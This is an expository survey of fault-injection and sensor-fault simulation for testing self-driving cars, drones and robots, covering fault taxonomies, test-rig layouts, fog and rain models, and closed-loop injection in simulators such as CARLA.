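# Fault injection and sensor manipulation in test environments for AI-driven vehicles, drones and robots

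## What these test rigs do and how they are put together

In fault injection, engineers deliberately introduce faults into a system and observe how it responds. Many of the faults that matter in self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots arrive through the sensors. A camera may stop delivering pictures, fog may scatter the pulses of a laser scanner, or a satellite receiver may lock onto a counterfeit signal. A test rig produces such an event on command and records what the machine does next. The rig may be a program on a workstation, a bench that holds the vehicle's own computer, or a complete vehicle on a closed track.

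A driverless delivery van might lose its front camera image halfway through a right turn. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) tested a similar failure by dropping camera frames while a simulated car drove round a sharp bend. Their driving computer received ten images a second and sent out a hundred control commands a second. At those rates, a gap of 1.5 seconds would leave about 150 commands without a fresh image, and a van at 18 km/h would travel 7.5 metres in that time. Older images and other sensors may or may not be enough to keep it in its lane.

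A developer testing on public roads would wait a long time for a camera to fail in mid-turn with a pedestrian on the crossing. Demonstrating a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, according to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, and a software change can require new evidence. The camera failure would be rare even over that distance. If it did happen, it would endanger other people on the road, and engineers could not easily repeat it to check a repair.

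### From fault to failure, or to nothing

Most driving systems run in a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, perception software turns the measurements into objects and lane edges, a planner picks a path, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. As the vehicle moves, the sensors take new measurements and the cycle repeats. A modular system runs these steps in separate programs, while an end-to-end system uses one learned model to map sensor data to commands. PilotNet, one of the two systems that Yuan and Kurdahi tested, maps front-camera images directly to steering. A test rig can read or alter data at a modular system's internal interfaces, such as the list of detected objects, but PilotNet has no such list.

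Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures in the loop. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026), a review of faults in the sensors that observe the outside world, takes its definitions of these terms from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour. In the van, the loose connector is the fault, the missing image is the error, and leaving the lane is the failure.

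The same chain repeats at every boundary inside the machine. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) explains that the failure of one component reaches the next as an external fault. When the camera stops delivering pictures, it has failed, and that failure is a fault in the perception software's input. A tester studying the van's steering can therefore leave the connector alone and start the chain further along, by deleting the image or by deleting the pedestrian from the object list.

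Many errors never become failures. According to Avižienis and colleagues, this can happen because the system contains redundancy, sometimes by accident, or because new data overwrite the wrong value in memory before anything reads it. Engineers call this masking, and it is common in driving systems. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) injected random faults into two industrial driving systems, from NVIDIA and Baidu, and 5,000 experiments over several weeks produced no safety hazards. Of the single-bit faults, 1.93 percent led to wrong actuator commands, and the driving system recovered every time. Another 7.35 percent of the injections crashed or froze the computer, which Jha and colleagues expect backup systems to handle.

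They attribute the masking to the design of the loop and to traffic conditions. Production systems recompute their output 60 to 100 times a second, so a brief wrong value has little time to reach the wheels. Filters and controllers also smooth out sudden jumps, and in many traffic situations there is enough free space for a wrong command to do no harm. In one of their tests, a car was travelling on a highway at 33.5 metres per second when another vehicle cut in, reducing the car's margin (the free distance ahead minus the distance it needed to stop) from 20 metres to 2. At that moment the injector changed the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashed. With a 20-metre margin, the same change might well have done no harm.

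The duration of a fault also matters. A transient fault disappears by itself, an intermittent fault comes and goes, and a permanent fault lasts until somebody repairs the part. Rapid recomputation helps mainly against transient faults. The van's camera gap would span at least 90 cycles at the rates above, and recomputing cannot recover a missing image. Other sensors may fill in, but Possenti and colleagues point out that software that fuses several sensors can hide a degraded one without identifying which sensor is at fault. A vehicle may therefore drive normally in a test even though one more fault could make it fail.

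### Component faults, difficult conditions and attacks

From here on, "disturbance" means anything a rig imposes on the machine, whatever its cause. The causes fall under three engineering disciplines.

Component faults, in which part of the machine no longer works as designed, fall under functional safety and ISO 26262. For example, pixels die, a laser diode loses power, a shifted bracket leaves the camera pointing a few degrees off, or a bit flips in a processor.

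In other cases every part works, but the conditions exceed what the sensor can handle. Low sun blinds a working camera, and heavy snow reflects laser pulses that should have reached the car ahead. ISO 21448, the standard for the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such hazards, and its term for the circumstances that provoke them is "triggering conditions". *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an obstruction such as an insect landed on the lens of a rear camera. The software that stitches the camera pictures into an all-round view then displayed a giant fly apparently blocking the surroundings.

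Deliberate manipulation is a security problem. An attacker may shine a laser into a camera, or spoof a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) by sending it false echoes that it registers as real. Avižienis and colleagues define an attack as a malicious external fault. They add that an external fault can harm a system only if the system already has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that makes the harm possible.

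A loose plug, the evening sun and a hostile laser can each leave the van without a usable picture, and the planner may receive the same input in all three cases. A rig can imitate all of them by blanking the image, but what the test result supports depends on the cause. Engineers can try to estimate how often a plug works loose, which is mostly unrelated to the traffic. Glare depends on the time of day and the van's heading, and can affect two cameras at once. An attacker can choose the junction, wait for a pedestrian and try again the next day, so a test that blanks the image at random moments gives little evidence that the van can withstand a deliberately timed attack. Causes can also combine, and Possenti and colleagues use a separate category for faults that arise only when several act together. Many papers, including theirs, use "fault" for environmental conditions as well as broken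 parts.

### The parts of a rig

Fault injection comes from computer engineering, and early examples involved computers for spacecraft and airliners. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's STAR computer, which began operating in 1969, replaced its own failed units with spares. Its builders wanted it partly as a laboratory tool for injecting transient and permanent faults (Avizienis, Gilley and colleagues, 1971, *The STAR (Self-Testing And Repairing) Computer*). In a programme for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Benson, Mulcare and Larsen injected 2,715 faults into a flight control computer for the Lockheed L-1011 airliner by forcing wrong signals onto its chip pins (1987, *Hardware Fault Insertion and Instrumentation System*). The system detected 96.3 percent of the faults while running its basic flight program and another 1.3 percent in an autopilot mode. The circuits that compare redundant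 outputs missed the remaining 2.4 percent, although a self-test found them. Benson and colleagues warned that such faults could accumulate unnoticed until a rarely used calculation activated them. By April 1997, when Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer surveyed the field in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, researchers were also injecting faults with software, electromagnetic fields and heavy-ion radiation. One Swedish rig had two processors in a vacuum chamber, one irradiated and the other kept as a reference.

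The layout that Hsueh and colleagues drew still fits a rig for vehicles, with a few parts renamed. The system under test is the driving, flying or manipulating system whose response testers want to study. The scenario gives it a task and surroundings, which for the van are the route, the junction, the parked cars and the pedestrian. The injector applies the disturbance according to a fault model, a rule that sets the kind, strength, start and duration. For the van, the rule might be to remove every front-camera frame for 1.5 seconds, starting when the steering angle passes ten degrees. The injection point is where the rule acts, anywhere from the air in front of the lens to the command sent to the steering motor. A monitor records each run, and a controller starts it, sets the parameters and collects the data.

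The last part is the reference run, or golden run, which is the same scenario without the disturbance. If the van clips the kerb with its camera blanked, the reference run helps show whether it would have done so anyway. One reference run is often too few, because some simulators give different results when the same test runs twice. Nascimento and colleagues instead compared large sets of runs, simulating cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights 8,695 times undisturbed and 9,661 times with one of six distortions in the information passed from perception to control. Five of the distortions, including missed and phantom objects, significantly raised the odds of a collision. The sixth, a linear drift, did not, but it significantly reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle, which a monitor that counted only crashes would have missed.

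### Where the test takes place

In an open-loop test, the machine processes a fixed recording. The toolkit that Possenti and colleagues published adds faults to camera, LiDAR and radar data from recorded drives. Such tests are cheap and exactly repeatable, and they can show that the perception software loses a pedestrian. But the recorded vehicle follows its old path whatever the software commands, so they can't show whether it would hit the pedestrian or brake in time once the picture returns. In a closed-loop test, the machine's actions change what it senses next. The two kinds of test can give different results about which inputs cause failures. Most of the L-1011 tests ran open loop, and the more persistent faults were then tested in closed loop with a simulated aircraft.

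Closed-loop test environments differ in how much of the machine and its surroundings is physically present. In software-in-the-loop (SiL) testing, the driving software runs against a simulated vehicle and world. Hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) testing connects the machine's real computer, or another real component, to the simulation. Yuan and Kurdahi used Ethernet to connect a workstation running CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to the kind of embedded computer a vehicle might carry. The workstation sent sensor data and received driving commands. In vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) testing, a real vehicle moves while a simulator supplies some or all of its sensor data. Mixed-reality testing adds virtual objects to live sensor data.

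| Environment | Surroundings | Sensor data | Driving computer | Vehicle motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiL | simulated | simulated | usually a workstation | simulated |
| HiL | simulated | usually simulated | real | simulated |
| ViL | partly or wholly virtual | partly or wholly simulated | usually real | real |
| Mixed reality | real place, some virtual objects | real, with virtual objects added | usually real | real |
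| Test track | real, often with dummies | real | real | real |

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) describes four of these environments, all except HiL, built around one small model car. In the ViL set-up, motion-capture cameras measured the car's position 100 times a second. The simulator moved a virtual copy of the car to the same position and rendered what its camera or LiDAR would detect there. The driving software used this rendered input to control the real car, whose new position went back to the simulator. For mixed reality, the simulator rendered only the virtual obstacles. The rig laid them over the live camera image. For the depth data, it used the nearer of the real and virtual readings at each pixel, so that a virtual box could hide the wall behind it. The car behaved differently across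 the environments, more because of the sensor data than because of how it moved.

The names in the table are only a rough guide to which components are real. In their 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that labels such as HiL and ViL do not settle this, and they classify each experiment by six items: the static scene, the other road users, perception, localization, actuation, and the computer with its driving software. In the model-car study, for example, the driving software ran on a workstation in all four environments, including the fully physical one, to keep delays comparable. None of those runs could therefore test how a vehicle's own computer handles late or missing frames.

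A tester therefore has to check that the disturbance enters through a part the test uses. On a test track, a cover over the lens blocks the van's camera. In a ViL test that takes every image from the simulator, the same cover has no effect, so the injector has to remove the frames from the simulated stream.

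## Fault models: turning a physical event into altered sensor data

Deleting the delivery van's camera frames uses one of the simplest fault models. Most physical events leave a sensor running but change its data, so the tester needs a rule for how each value changes. That rule depends on the form of the data, so modelling a single rain shower requires different rules for a camera, a LiDAR and a scanning radar. A camera image is a grid of colour values. A LiDAR scan, or point cloud, is a list of points, each with a position and an intensity (the strength of the returning pulse). A scanning radar produces a table of echo strengths. In the recordings that Possenti and colleagues used, this table has 400 rows, one per direction, and 3,360 columns, one for every six centimetres of distance.

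### Five origins and 94 routines

Possenti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano released a toolkit of 94 routines, which they sort by the root cause of the fault.

| Origin | Examples | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | cracked lens, weak laser diode, dead antenna elements | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environmental | fog, mud on the protective window, pulses from another LiDAR | 13 | 10 | 11 |
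| Calibration | shifted mounting, wrong white balance | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Software | lost data packets, frozen stream, late frames | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Combined | cracked lens with condensation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 41 | 27 | 26 |

The software row covers only programs inside the sensor, such as the firmware that turns raw pixel values into a colour picture. The scheme excludes errors in the driving system's own perception software and false signals from an adversary. Radar has only three hardware routines, partly because researchers have documented few radar hardware faults.

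Physical causes and routines do not correspond one to one. Rain, fog and airborne dust share one LiDAR routine because they affect a scan in much the same way. Heat can count as a hardware fault when it bends a radar's housing and as a calibration fault when it makes the measurements drift. Classifying faults matters mostly for the safety analysis after a test. Calibration and software faults, like broken parts, fall mainly under ISO 26262, while a cracked lens that lets in moisture involves both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

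### Broken parts, loose mountings and late frames

*Generating camera failures as a class of physics-based adversarial examples* (Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari, 2024) imitates a cracked lens by simulating how the glass breaks. The simulation scatters 100,000 points over a virtual pane and joins them into triangles. A blow at a random point and angle puts the pane under stress, and the glass breaks where the stress exceeds its strength, allowing for a safety factor. The crack then runs from point to point along whichever path relieves the most stress. The program draws the crack, making it wider where the stress is higher, and lays it partly transparent over an undamaged photograph.

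For comparison, they collected 65 stock photographs of broken glass and made 10,000 overlays from them by shifting and flipping. They then measured an object detector's average precision on street images. This score reflects both missed and false detections and reaches 100 for a perfect detector. For cars, it fell from 59.0 on the original images to 57.7 with simulated cracks, but to 50.7 with photographed ones. The pedestrian score, however, rose from 25.6 to 69.7 with the photographed cracks. Broken glass is unlikely to have improved detection, and the scores for cracked images cover only objects behind the cracks, so they may describe a different set of pedestrians. The same problem could affect the car scores.

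Prabhakar and colleagues also left out refraction and glare. Their photographs are limited too, because a crack in a real lens sits far too close to the camera to be in focus and would blur the picture more than draw sharp lines across it. The Milan routine for a broken lens does bend the image locally around the cracks, but nobody has compared its output with pictures from a damaged camera.

A short formula can model some hardware faults. A radar antenna made of many elements adds up their signals, so when a fraction f of the elements fails, the toolkit changes the antenna's gain by 20 log₁₀(1 − f) decibels. If a quarter of the elements fail, the summed signal falls to 0.75 of its original amplitude and 0.56 of its original power, a loss of about 2.5 dB. If half fail, the loss is 6 dB. The formula covers only the gain, but dead elements also distort the beam, which makes the radar's angle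 measurements less accurate.

A loosened mounting is easier to simulate than a crack. The injector rotates or shifts every LiDAR point by the same amount but leaves the stored calibration unchanged, so the driving software still matches points to pixels as if the sensor had not moved. A one-degree rotation shifts the apparent position of a pedestrian 50 metres away by about 90 centimetres. The scan keeps all its points, so a monitor that only counts points would miss the fault. A rotation about the sensor also leaves the measured distances unchanged. To simulate a rattling bracket, another routine oscillates the sensor's pitch and roll during each sweep.

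The toolkit simulates late data by delivering an older, unaltered frame in place of the current one. The delay is one, two, four or eight frames, depending on severity. At ten frames a second, a four-frame delay lasts 0.4 seconds, and a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 6 metres in that time. The radar in the same recordings turns only four times a second, so its four-frame delay lasts one second, in which the car covers 15 metres. The toolkit labels both delays "severe", so a tester who wants to compare the two sensors would do better to set the delay in seconds.

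A related camera routine blends an earlier frame with the current one. At the severe level, each output pixel is 65 percent of the current image and 35 percent of the image from four frames earlier, so a moving car appears twice.

When a sensor's driver crashes, the toolkit repeats the last healthy picture for a camera and delivers an empty scan for LiDAR or radar. Driving software can easily notice an empty scan, but a repeated picture looks healthy, so the software has to compare it with earlier frames or check its timestamp.

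### Fog

Fog weakens light by scattering it. The extinction coefficient σ describes how much light the fog removes per metre. A LiDAR pulse crosses the fog twice, on the way to the object and back, so a return from distance r keeps a fraction exp(−2σr) of its clear-air intensity. Weather reports give visibility instead of σ. The toolkit converts one to the other with the Koschmieder relation, V = 3.912/σ, where V is the distance at which an object's contrast against its background falls to 2 percent.

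For a visibility of 50 metres, σ is 3.912/50, or about 0.078 per metre. A LiDAR return from 20 metres then keeps exp(−2 × 0.078 × 20), or about 4 percent, of its intensity. For a camera, light travels only one way, from the object to the lens, so an object at the same distance keeps about 21 percent of its contrast.

The toolkit also deletes every return from beyond the visibility distance, V. At that distance only 0.04 percent of the intensity remains, because the light falls to 2 percent on each leg of the journey. A real LiDAR has no such fixed cut-off. It may fail to detect a dark coat much nearer than V, and the distance at which it can detect a reflective road sign depends on the laser and the detector. Possenti and colleagues use the relation as a convenient scale of severity and do not claim that it predicts the sensor's range.

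The constant relating visibility V to the extinction coefficient σ also varies between models. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021), which describes a widely used algorithm, pairs a visibility of about 50 metres with an extinction coefficient of 0.06, which corresponds to V = 3/σ and a threshold of 5 percent. A return from 20 metres would then keep 9 percent of its intensity, about twice as much as under the Milan formula. Two teams could both report testing in "50-metre fog" when their fog was noticeably different, so a test report should give σ as well as V.

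Fog also reflects some of the light straight back to the sensor, which can register as an object. For each point in a clear-weather scan, the 2021 algorithm calculates the weakened return from the real object and the strongest echo from the fog in front of it. If the fog echo is stronger, the algorithm moves the point to the position of that echo. Across a whole scan, this produces a half circle of false points close to the vehicle, similar to one in real foggy scans. An earlier simulation that only approximated the fog echo did not reproduce the half circle.

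According to *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), there is still no established standard for simulating fog in LiDAR data. The study notes that the 2021 model was designed to reproduce measurements from a 30-metre fog chamber. Using it on open roads therefore extends it beyond the distances checked in the chamber.

### Rain

Raindrops are large and sparse enough to simulate individually. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) describes a LiDAR model that fills the sensor's view with spheres in realistic raindrop sizes. Because a laser beam widens as it travels, the model represents each beam as a bundle of rays and calculates the share that hits drops. Depending on this "hit ratio", the model keeps the original point, alters it or deletes it. The tester sets the rainfall rate and the number of drops per volume of air.

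The drop sizes usually come from a textbook curve, the Marshall–Palmer distribution, in which the number of drops falls exponentially with diameter, and more slowly in heavier rain. *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect* (Haider, Pigniczki and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the average drop measures about 0.44 millimetres across in rain of 16 millimetres per hour, and about 0.64 millimetres at 98 millimetres per hour. Fog droplets are roughly a hundred times smaller than raindrops, but a cubic metre of air holds about a thousand times as many of them. In the paper's measurements, dense fog weakened the laser signal more than heavy rain did.

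Rain weakens radar waves only modestly. The toolkit calculates the loss with an International Telecommunication Union formula, γ = kRᵅ, where γ is the loss in decibels per kilometre, R is the rainfall rate in millimetres per hour, and k and α depend on the radar's frequency and polarisation. If γ were 10 dB per kilometre, an echo from a car 100 metres ahead would lose 2 dB over the 200-metre round trip.

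To simulate rain for a camera, the program has to draw the drops into the image. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) does this by combining a simulator of falling drops with a model of how they change the light that reaches the camera. When this rain was added to three driving datasets, performance fell by about 15 percent in object detection and 60 percent in semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a class such as road or pavement. Errors in depth estimation grew sixfold. The same rain setting can therefore affect some parts of the driving software much more than others.

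### Severity, timing and records

Most routines in the Milan toolkit have four severity levels: mild, moderate, severe and extreme. Faults that are either present or absent, such as a dead data link, have no levels. Each level is a preset of the routine's parameters, based on a physical formula where one exists, as for fog. Possenti and colleagues chose the other presets by judgement, making each level stronger than the one before. They have not calibrated any of the presets against measurements from damaged sensors, so "severe" mud and a "severe" crack may not be equally serious or common.

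The severity levels are also a poor guide to how much of the data changes. In the published example scan at the severe setting, a radar pointing slightly to one side altered 90 percent of the cells in the table because every echo moved. False echoes from reflections altered only about 1 percent, but they added phantom objects at twice the distance of the strongest reflectors.

*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, bases such levels on real photographs. It uses two image statistics that separate real rain from clear weather, and two more for snow. At each level of synthetic rain or snow, these statistics must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of their values in real bad-weather photographs. This rules out unrealistically heavy or faint weather, but *CrowdCC* notes that it doesn't establish whether software that copes with the synthetic rain also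 copes with real rain.

The tester also decides when the fault occurs. The toolkit groups faulty frames into bursts, each an unbroken run of frames with the same fault. For the van's blind turn, a tester could plan a burst of 15 faulty camera frames, lasting 1.5 seconds at ten frames a second. The toolkit can instead draw bursts at random from a chosen range of lengths until it reaches a set number of bursts or a target share of faulty frames. Faults that develop slowly, such as an ageing laser, can climb from mild to extreme over several bursts. The toolkit can also keep the beginning and end of the recording clean to give a fault detector normal data for comparison.

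Within a burst of frames, some patterns must stay still and others must change. A crack or a patch of mud keeps the same shape from frame to frame, while snowflakes appear in new places. If a program drew a new crack in every frame, the crack would flicker, and software that compares successive frames might filter it out as noise. Snow that stayed fixed to the same pixels would look like dirt on the lens. Condensation on a cracked lens needs both a fixed crack and changing moisture.

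All random choices follow from one starting number, the master seed. The toolkit also labels every frame with the fault, its origin, the affected part of the sensor, the severity, the burst and the seeds, so another laboratory with the clean recording and these labels can recreate each faulty frame exactly. The seed can strongly affect the result. For some of their published LiDAR examples, Possenti and colleagues tried 100 seeds and picked the one that hid the most distant points, so that readers could see the effect. A tester who ran one arbitrary seed might see a much weaker effect from the same fault at the same severity, so several seeds per setting would give a fairer picture.

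False LiDAR points from the toolkit have two blank data fields, which makes them easy to find afterwards. A fault detector trained with access to those fields could learn to look for the blanks and would then fail on real fog, where the false points have normal entries.

### What these models leave out

The Milan toolkit alters data in the form in which driving software usually receives them, so it can work with public recordings from many sensors. A real disturbance acts earlier. Fog, for example, changes the light before it enters the lens, and the camera then sets its exposure, reduces noise and adjusts colours for the foggy scene. A program that adds fog to a finished picture starts with an image the camera had adjusted for clear air. *SynFog* (2024) models more of this chain, from the light in the scene to the final image. It also compares real images from a fog chamber with simulated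 images from a virtual copy of the chamber, before the usual brightness adjustments. The copy has the same lighting and the same fog density, which was measured with a laser in the real chamber.

LiDAR has a similar problem. The sensor records light over time, searches the signal for peaks and reports each accepted peak as a point in the point cloud. Haider and colleagues explain that light scattered back by fog or rain raises the background noise, which can hide a dark object close to the sensor. Scattering can also shift a peak, making the measured distance slightly wrong. A program that edits only the finished point cloud lacks the signal needed to calculate these effects, and it may add a false point for a scattered ray that a real sensor would have rejected as noise.

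Most fog models also assume that fog is equally dense everywhere. *Fog-FWL* (2026) points out that these models treat every laser ray alike, although real fog can gather in front of one object and leave the one beside it clear. With the Milan formula and σ at 0.078, a 10-metre bank of fog in front of a parked car would cut the intensity of the car's returns to 21 percent, while returns from a pedestrian beside the bank would keep their full intensity. *Fog-FWL* fills the simulated scene with fog of varying density and calculates the full light signal over time. It also includes light that the fog scatters onto an object, which then reflects it.

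Combinations are the weakest part of the toolkit. Each frame can have at most one fault entry, so simulating a camera with dead pixels in rain requires a special combined routine, and the toolkit has only nine of these across all three sensors. Possenti and colleagues built these routines from faults already in their list rather than from observed failures, so the routines may miss ways in which real faults make each other worse. The program also processes each sensor separately. To simulate a single fog bank that affects both camera and LiDAR, the tester has to align two fault plans, and the two "severe" fogs may still differ in density. The Clear2Fog software behind *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* links the camera and LiDAR fog for this reason.

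Possenti and colleagues conclude that results from their toolkit show how sensitive a system is to a type of fault and should not be used as quantitative safety figures. A tester can use the results to find that a pedestrian detector fails under mild mud and tolerates heavy noise, but not to calculate how often the detector will fail on the road.

### Comparisons with measured data

Haider and colleagues compared their LiDAR model with a real sensor in artificial rain and fog. They placed dark plates, which reflected 3 or 10 percent of the light, at known distances and recorded both the raw signal and the resulting point cloud. The table gives the average difference between simulated and measured values, as a percentage of the measured value.

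| Quantity | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening of the signal | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Share of the target's points still detected | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| False points | 14.7% | 48.2% |

The model predicts fairly well whether the sensor will still detect the plate. It is much worse at predicting how many false points the fog will create, and those points could make a vehicle brake when nothing is there. Haider and colleagues had not measured the droplet sizes in their fog, and they found it hard to keep the fog equally dense throughout the test area.

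For rain they did have measured drop sizes. Replacing these with the Marshall–Palmer curve almost doubled the error in signal weakening, from 16.2 to 31.6 percent. Many weather simulators rely on a textbook curve of this kind, so a tester should expect errors nearer the larger figure unless somebody has measured the local rain. Sprinkler drops may also differ from natural rain, so even the smaller figure may not hold on the road.

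Another check compares how perception software performs on synthetic and real bad weather, rather than comparing the sensor signals themselves. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took segmentation models trained on clear street images and tested each one on 15 synthetic corruptions, at the third of five severity levels, and on real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night from similar places. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relation.

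The correlation averaged 0.759 across all corruptions, which they consider strong enough to use synthetic corruptions in place of real ones for comparing models. Results for single conditions varied widely. Synthetic snow matched real snow well, at 0.867, although the pictures look different to people. Synthetic fog matched real fog at only 0.349. A transparent overlay made from photographs of frost predicted performance in real fog much better, at 0.680. Synthetic brightness matched real night poorly, at 0.270, which is less surprising because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

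Correlation is also of limited use for safety tests because it shows only whether models that do well on synthetic snow tend to do well on real snow. Every model could lose twice as much accuracy in real snow as in synthetic snow, and the correlation would still be high. The results of Agnihotri and colleagues therefore support using synthetic snow to choose between two models, but provide little evidence of whether the chosen model is good enough for a winter road.

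For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) drove about 700 kilometres in and around Beijing in the winter of 2023–24, using a camera, a LiDAR and two radars to record the effects of real fog, snow, glare and sensor misalignment. They trained detectors only on clear-weather data, then compared the detectors' scores on the real disturbances with those on clear recordings altered by existing simulation tools. The table shows some of the scores for detecting cars, where 100 is perfect.

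| Disturbance and sensor | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Light snow, camera | 25.2 | 21.8 to 31.4 |
| Fog, camera | 7.9 | 22.7 to 30.6 |
| Fog, LiDAR | 37.6 | 24.4 |
| Fog, one of the radars | 9.0 | 28.6 |
| Misalignment, LiDAR | 40.2 | 3.7 to 6.8 |

The camera rows leave out one tool that scored exactly 38.78 in all six camera conditions, which suggests that it never changed the images. The other tools came close to the real result for light snow. In the table, simulated fog seems to degrade camera performance too little and LiDAR performance too much.

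The radar row casts doubt on that reading, because radar scored only 9.0 in real fog even though fog hardly affects it. The real and simulated sets come from different recordings, and the recordings made in real fog probably contained cars that were harder to detect for reasons unrelated to the weather. This may also explain some of the camera's low score. Wang and colleagues would have needed clear-weather recordings of the same streets with similar traffic to separate the two effects.

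The misalignment scores may also differ because of how the cars were labeled. In the real recordings, people drew the box around each car directly on the LiDAR points, so the boxes still matched the points when the LiDAR and camera were misaligned. The simulation tools moved the points but apparently left the boxes where they had been in the clean data, so a detector that found a car at its shifted position would be counted as wrong. This penalty is fair if the test is meant to measure how well the vehicle locates the car's true position, but it did not apply to the real recordings.

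Some researchers now avoid formulas and train a generator on real bad-weather scans. *WeatherGen* (2025) was trained on recordings of dense fog, heavy snow and rain, and its output resembled real scans more closely than the output of several formula-based simulators did. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also argues that physical formulas oversimplify weather, and adds a learned model to them. A formula still lets a tester control the effect directly, by halving σ for example, and *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* chose a physical model partly for that control. Learned generators also need many real examples, which weather recordings can supply, but public datasets contain very few scans from a LiDAR with a failing laser or a worn bearing.

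## Injecting sensor faults into a simulated drive

A detector may miss a pedestrian when testers add fog or mud to a recording. To find out whether the van would then hit the pedestrian, they need a closed-loop test. They usually start in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt.

### One cycle of the loop

CARLA, the simulator in Yuan and Kurdahi's rig, has two halves. A server holds the virtual town, calculates how everything in it moves and renders what each sensor would detect. A client reads those data and sends commands back. Matos, Durães and Cunha (2025), in *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation*, used CARLA to test Autoware, an open-source modular driving system. A bridge program translated the simulator's data into the messages of ROS (Robot Operating System), software that lets robot programs exchange data on named channels. Their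 injector sits in this bridge, and one cycle runs as follows:

1. The server advances the virtual world by one time step and renders the sensor readings from the vehicle's current position.
2. The bridge receives the readings. The injector checks whether the vehicle has reached the place on the map where the fault should start, and whether the fault's duration has run out.
3. If the fault is active, the injector changes the values or withholds the message. Otherwise it leaves the message alone.
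4. Autoware uses whatever arrives to locate the vehicle, find obstacles, plan a path and calculate the steering, throttle and brake commands.
5. The bridge returns the commands to the server, which moves the vehicle. The next readings come from the new position.

If a false reading turns the van two degrees off course at 5 metres per second, the van will be 17 centimetres to the side one second later, and even a LiDAR with no fault will measure a different distance to the kerb. The software may use that measurement to steer back, or further false readings may cause it to steer the van onto the pavement.

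In CARLA's asynchronous mode, the server doesn't wait for the client, so a slow workstation adds unplanned delays. In synchronous mode, which Matos and colleagues used, the server waits for a signal from the client before each step, so the order of events no longer depends on the computer's speed. This makes runs easier to repeat, but it can also hide slow software. If the bridge waits for a command before every step, a planner that takes two seconds to react to a pedestrian still brakes on time in the simulation.

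### AVFI and Kayotee

In 2018, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues described an early rig of this kind in *AVFI*. They put an injector between CARLA and a neural network that drove using a single front camera. The injector added noise, a blocked area or water drops to each image from the server before forwarding it to the network. It could also delay the network's commands. A delay of 30 frames, or two seconds at the simulation's 15 frames a second, significantly increased traffic violations per kilometre.

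*Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) injected faults into a more complex system, NVIDIA's own driving software. Its injector could change camera frames and also variables inside the software, such as the number, class or coordinates of detected objects. It could give a variable a random value, hold it at a fixed one, scale it or remove it. The paper contributes only a method, because proprietary restrictions kept the numerical results out.

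In any closed-loop test, once an altered command has moved the vehicle, the disturbed run and the reference run no longer show the same scene, so comparing them frame by frame is of little use for identifying what the injector changed. Two undisturbed runs can also differ. The Kayotee team therefore synchronised the programs and used undisturbed runs to find the normal range of each monitored value. They counted a fault as activated if a value left its range or the software hung or crashed, and as masked otherwise.

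### Three places to insert the fault

A tester can insert a fault in the simulated sensor, in the messages between the simulator and the driving software, or in the list of objects that the perception module passes to the planner.

| Injection point | Can represent | Leaves out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the simulated sensor | fog, glare, dirt on the lens, a shifted mounting | whatever the simulator's sensor model leaves out | highest: full rendering and a detailed sensor model |
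| Message channel | lost, late, frozen, noisy or altered readings | how the event changes processing inside the sensor | full rendering and perception |
| Object list | missed, false, misplaced or late objects | the sensors and the perception software | lowest: no sensor data needed |

When a tester adds fog to the virtual town, the same fog affects the camera and the LiDAR, and the simulated camera can adjust its exposure if the simulator models that. But the computing load is heavy. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) note in *PEM* that a synthetic camera has to produce images at the resolution and rate of the real one, and that simulating sensors with high physical fidelity remains difficult. According to *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the load also hinders real-time tests, which matters once testers connect real hardware.

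Testers can inject faults on the message channel without changing the driving software, and this also works for end-to-end systems that have no object list. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes such a test in CARLA, with the camera, the LiDAR or both corrupted. The corruption affected every frame of a route, so the runs tested driving with a faulty sensor but not the onset of a fault during a drive. Fault libraries for this injection point are growing, and the one in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) has 16 camera and 8 LiDAR fault types.

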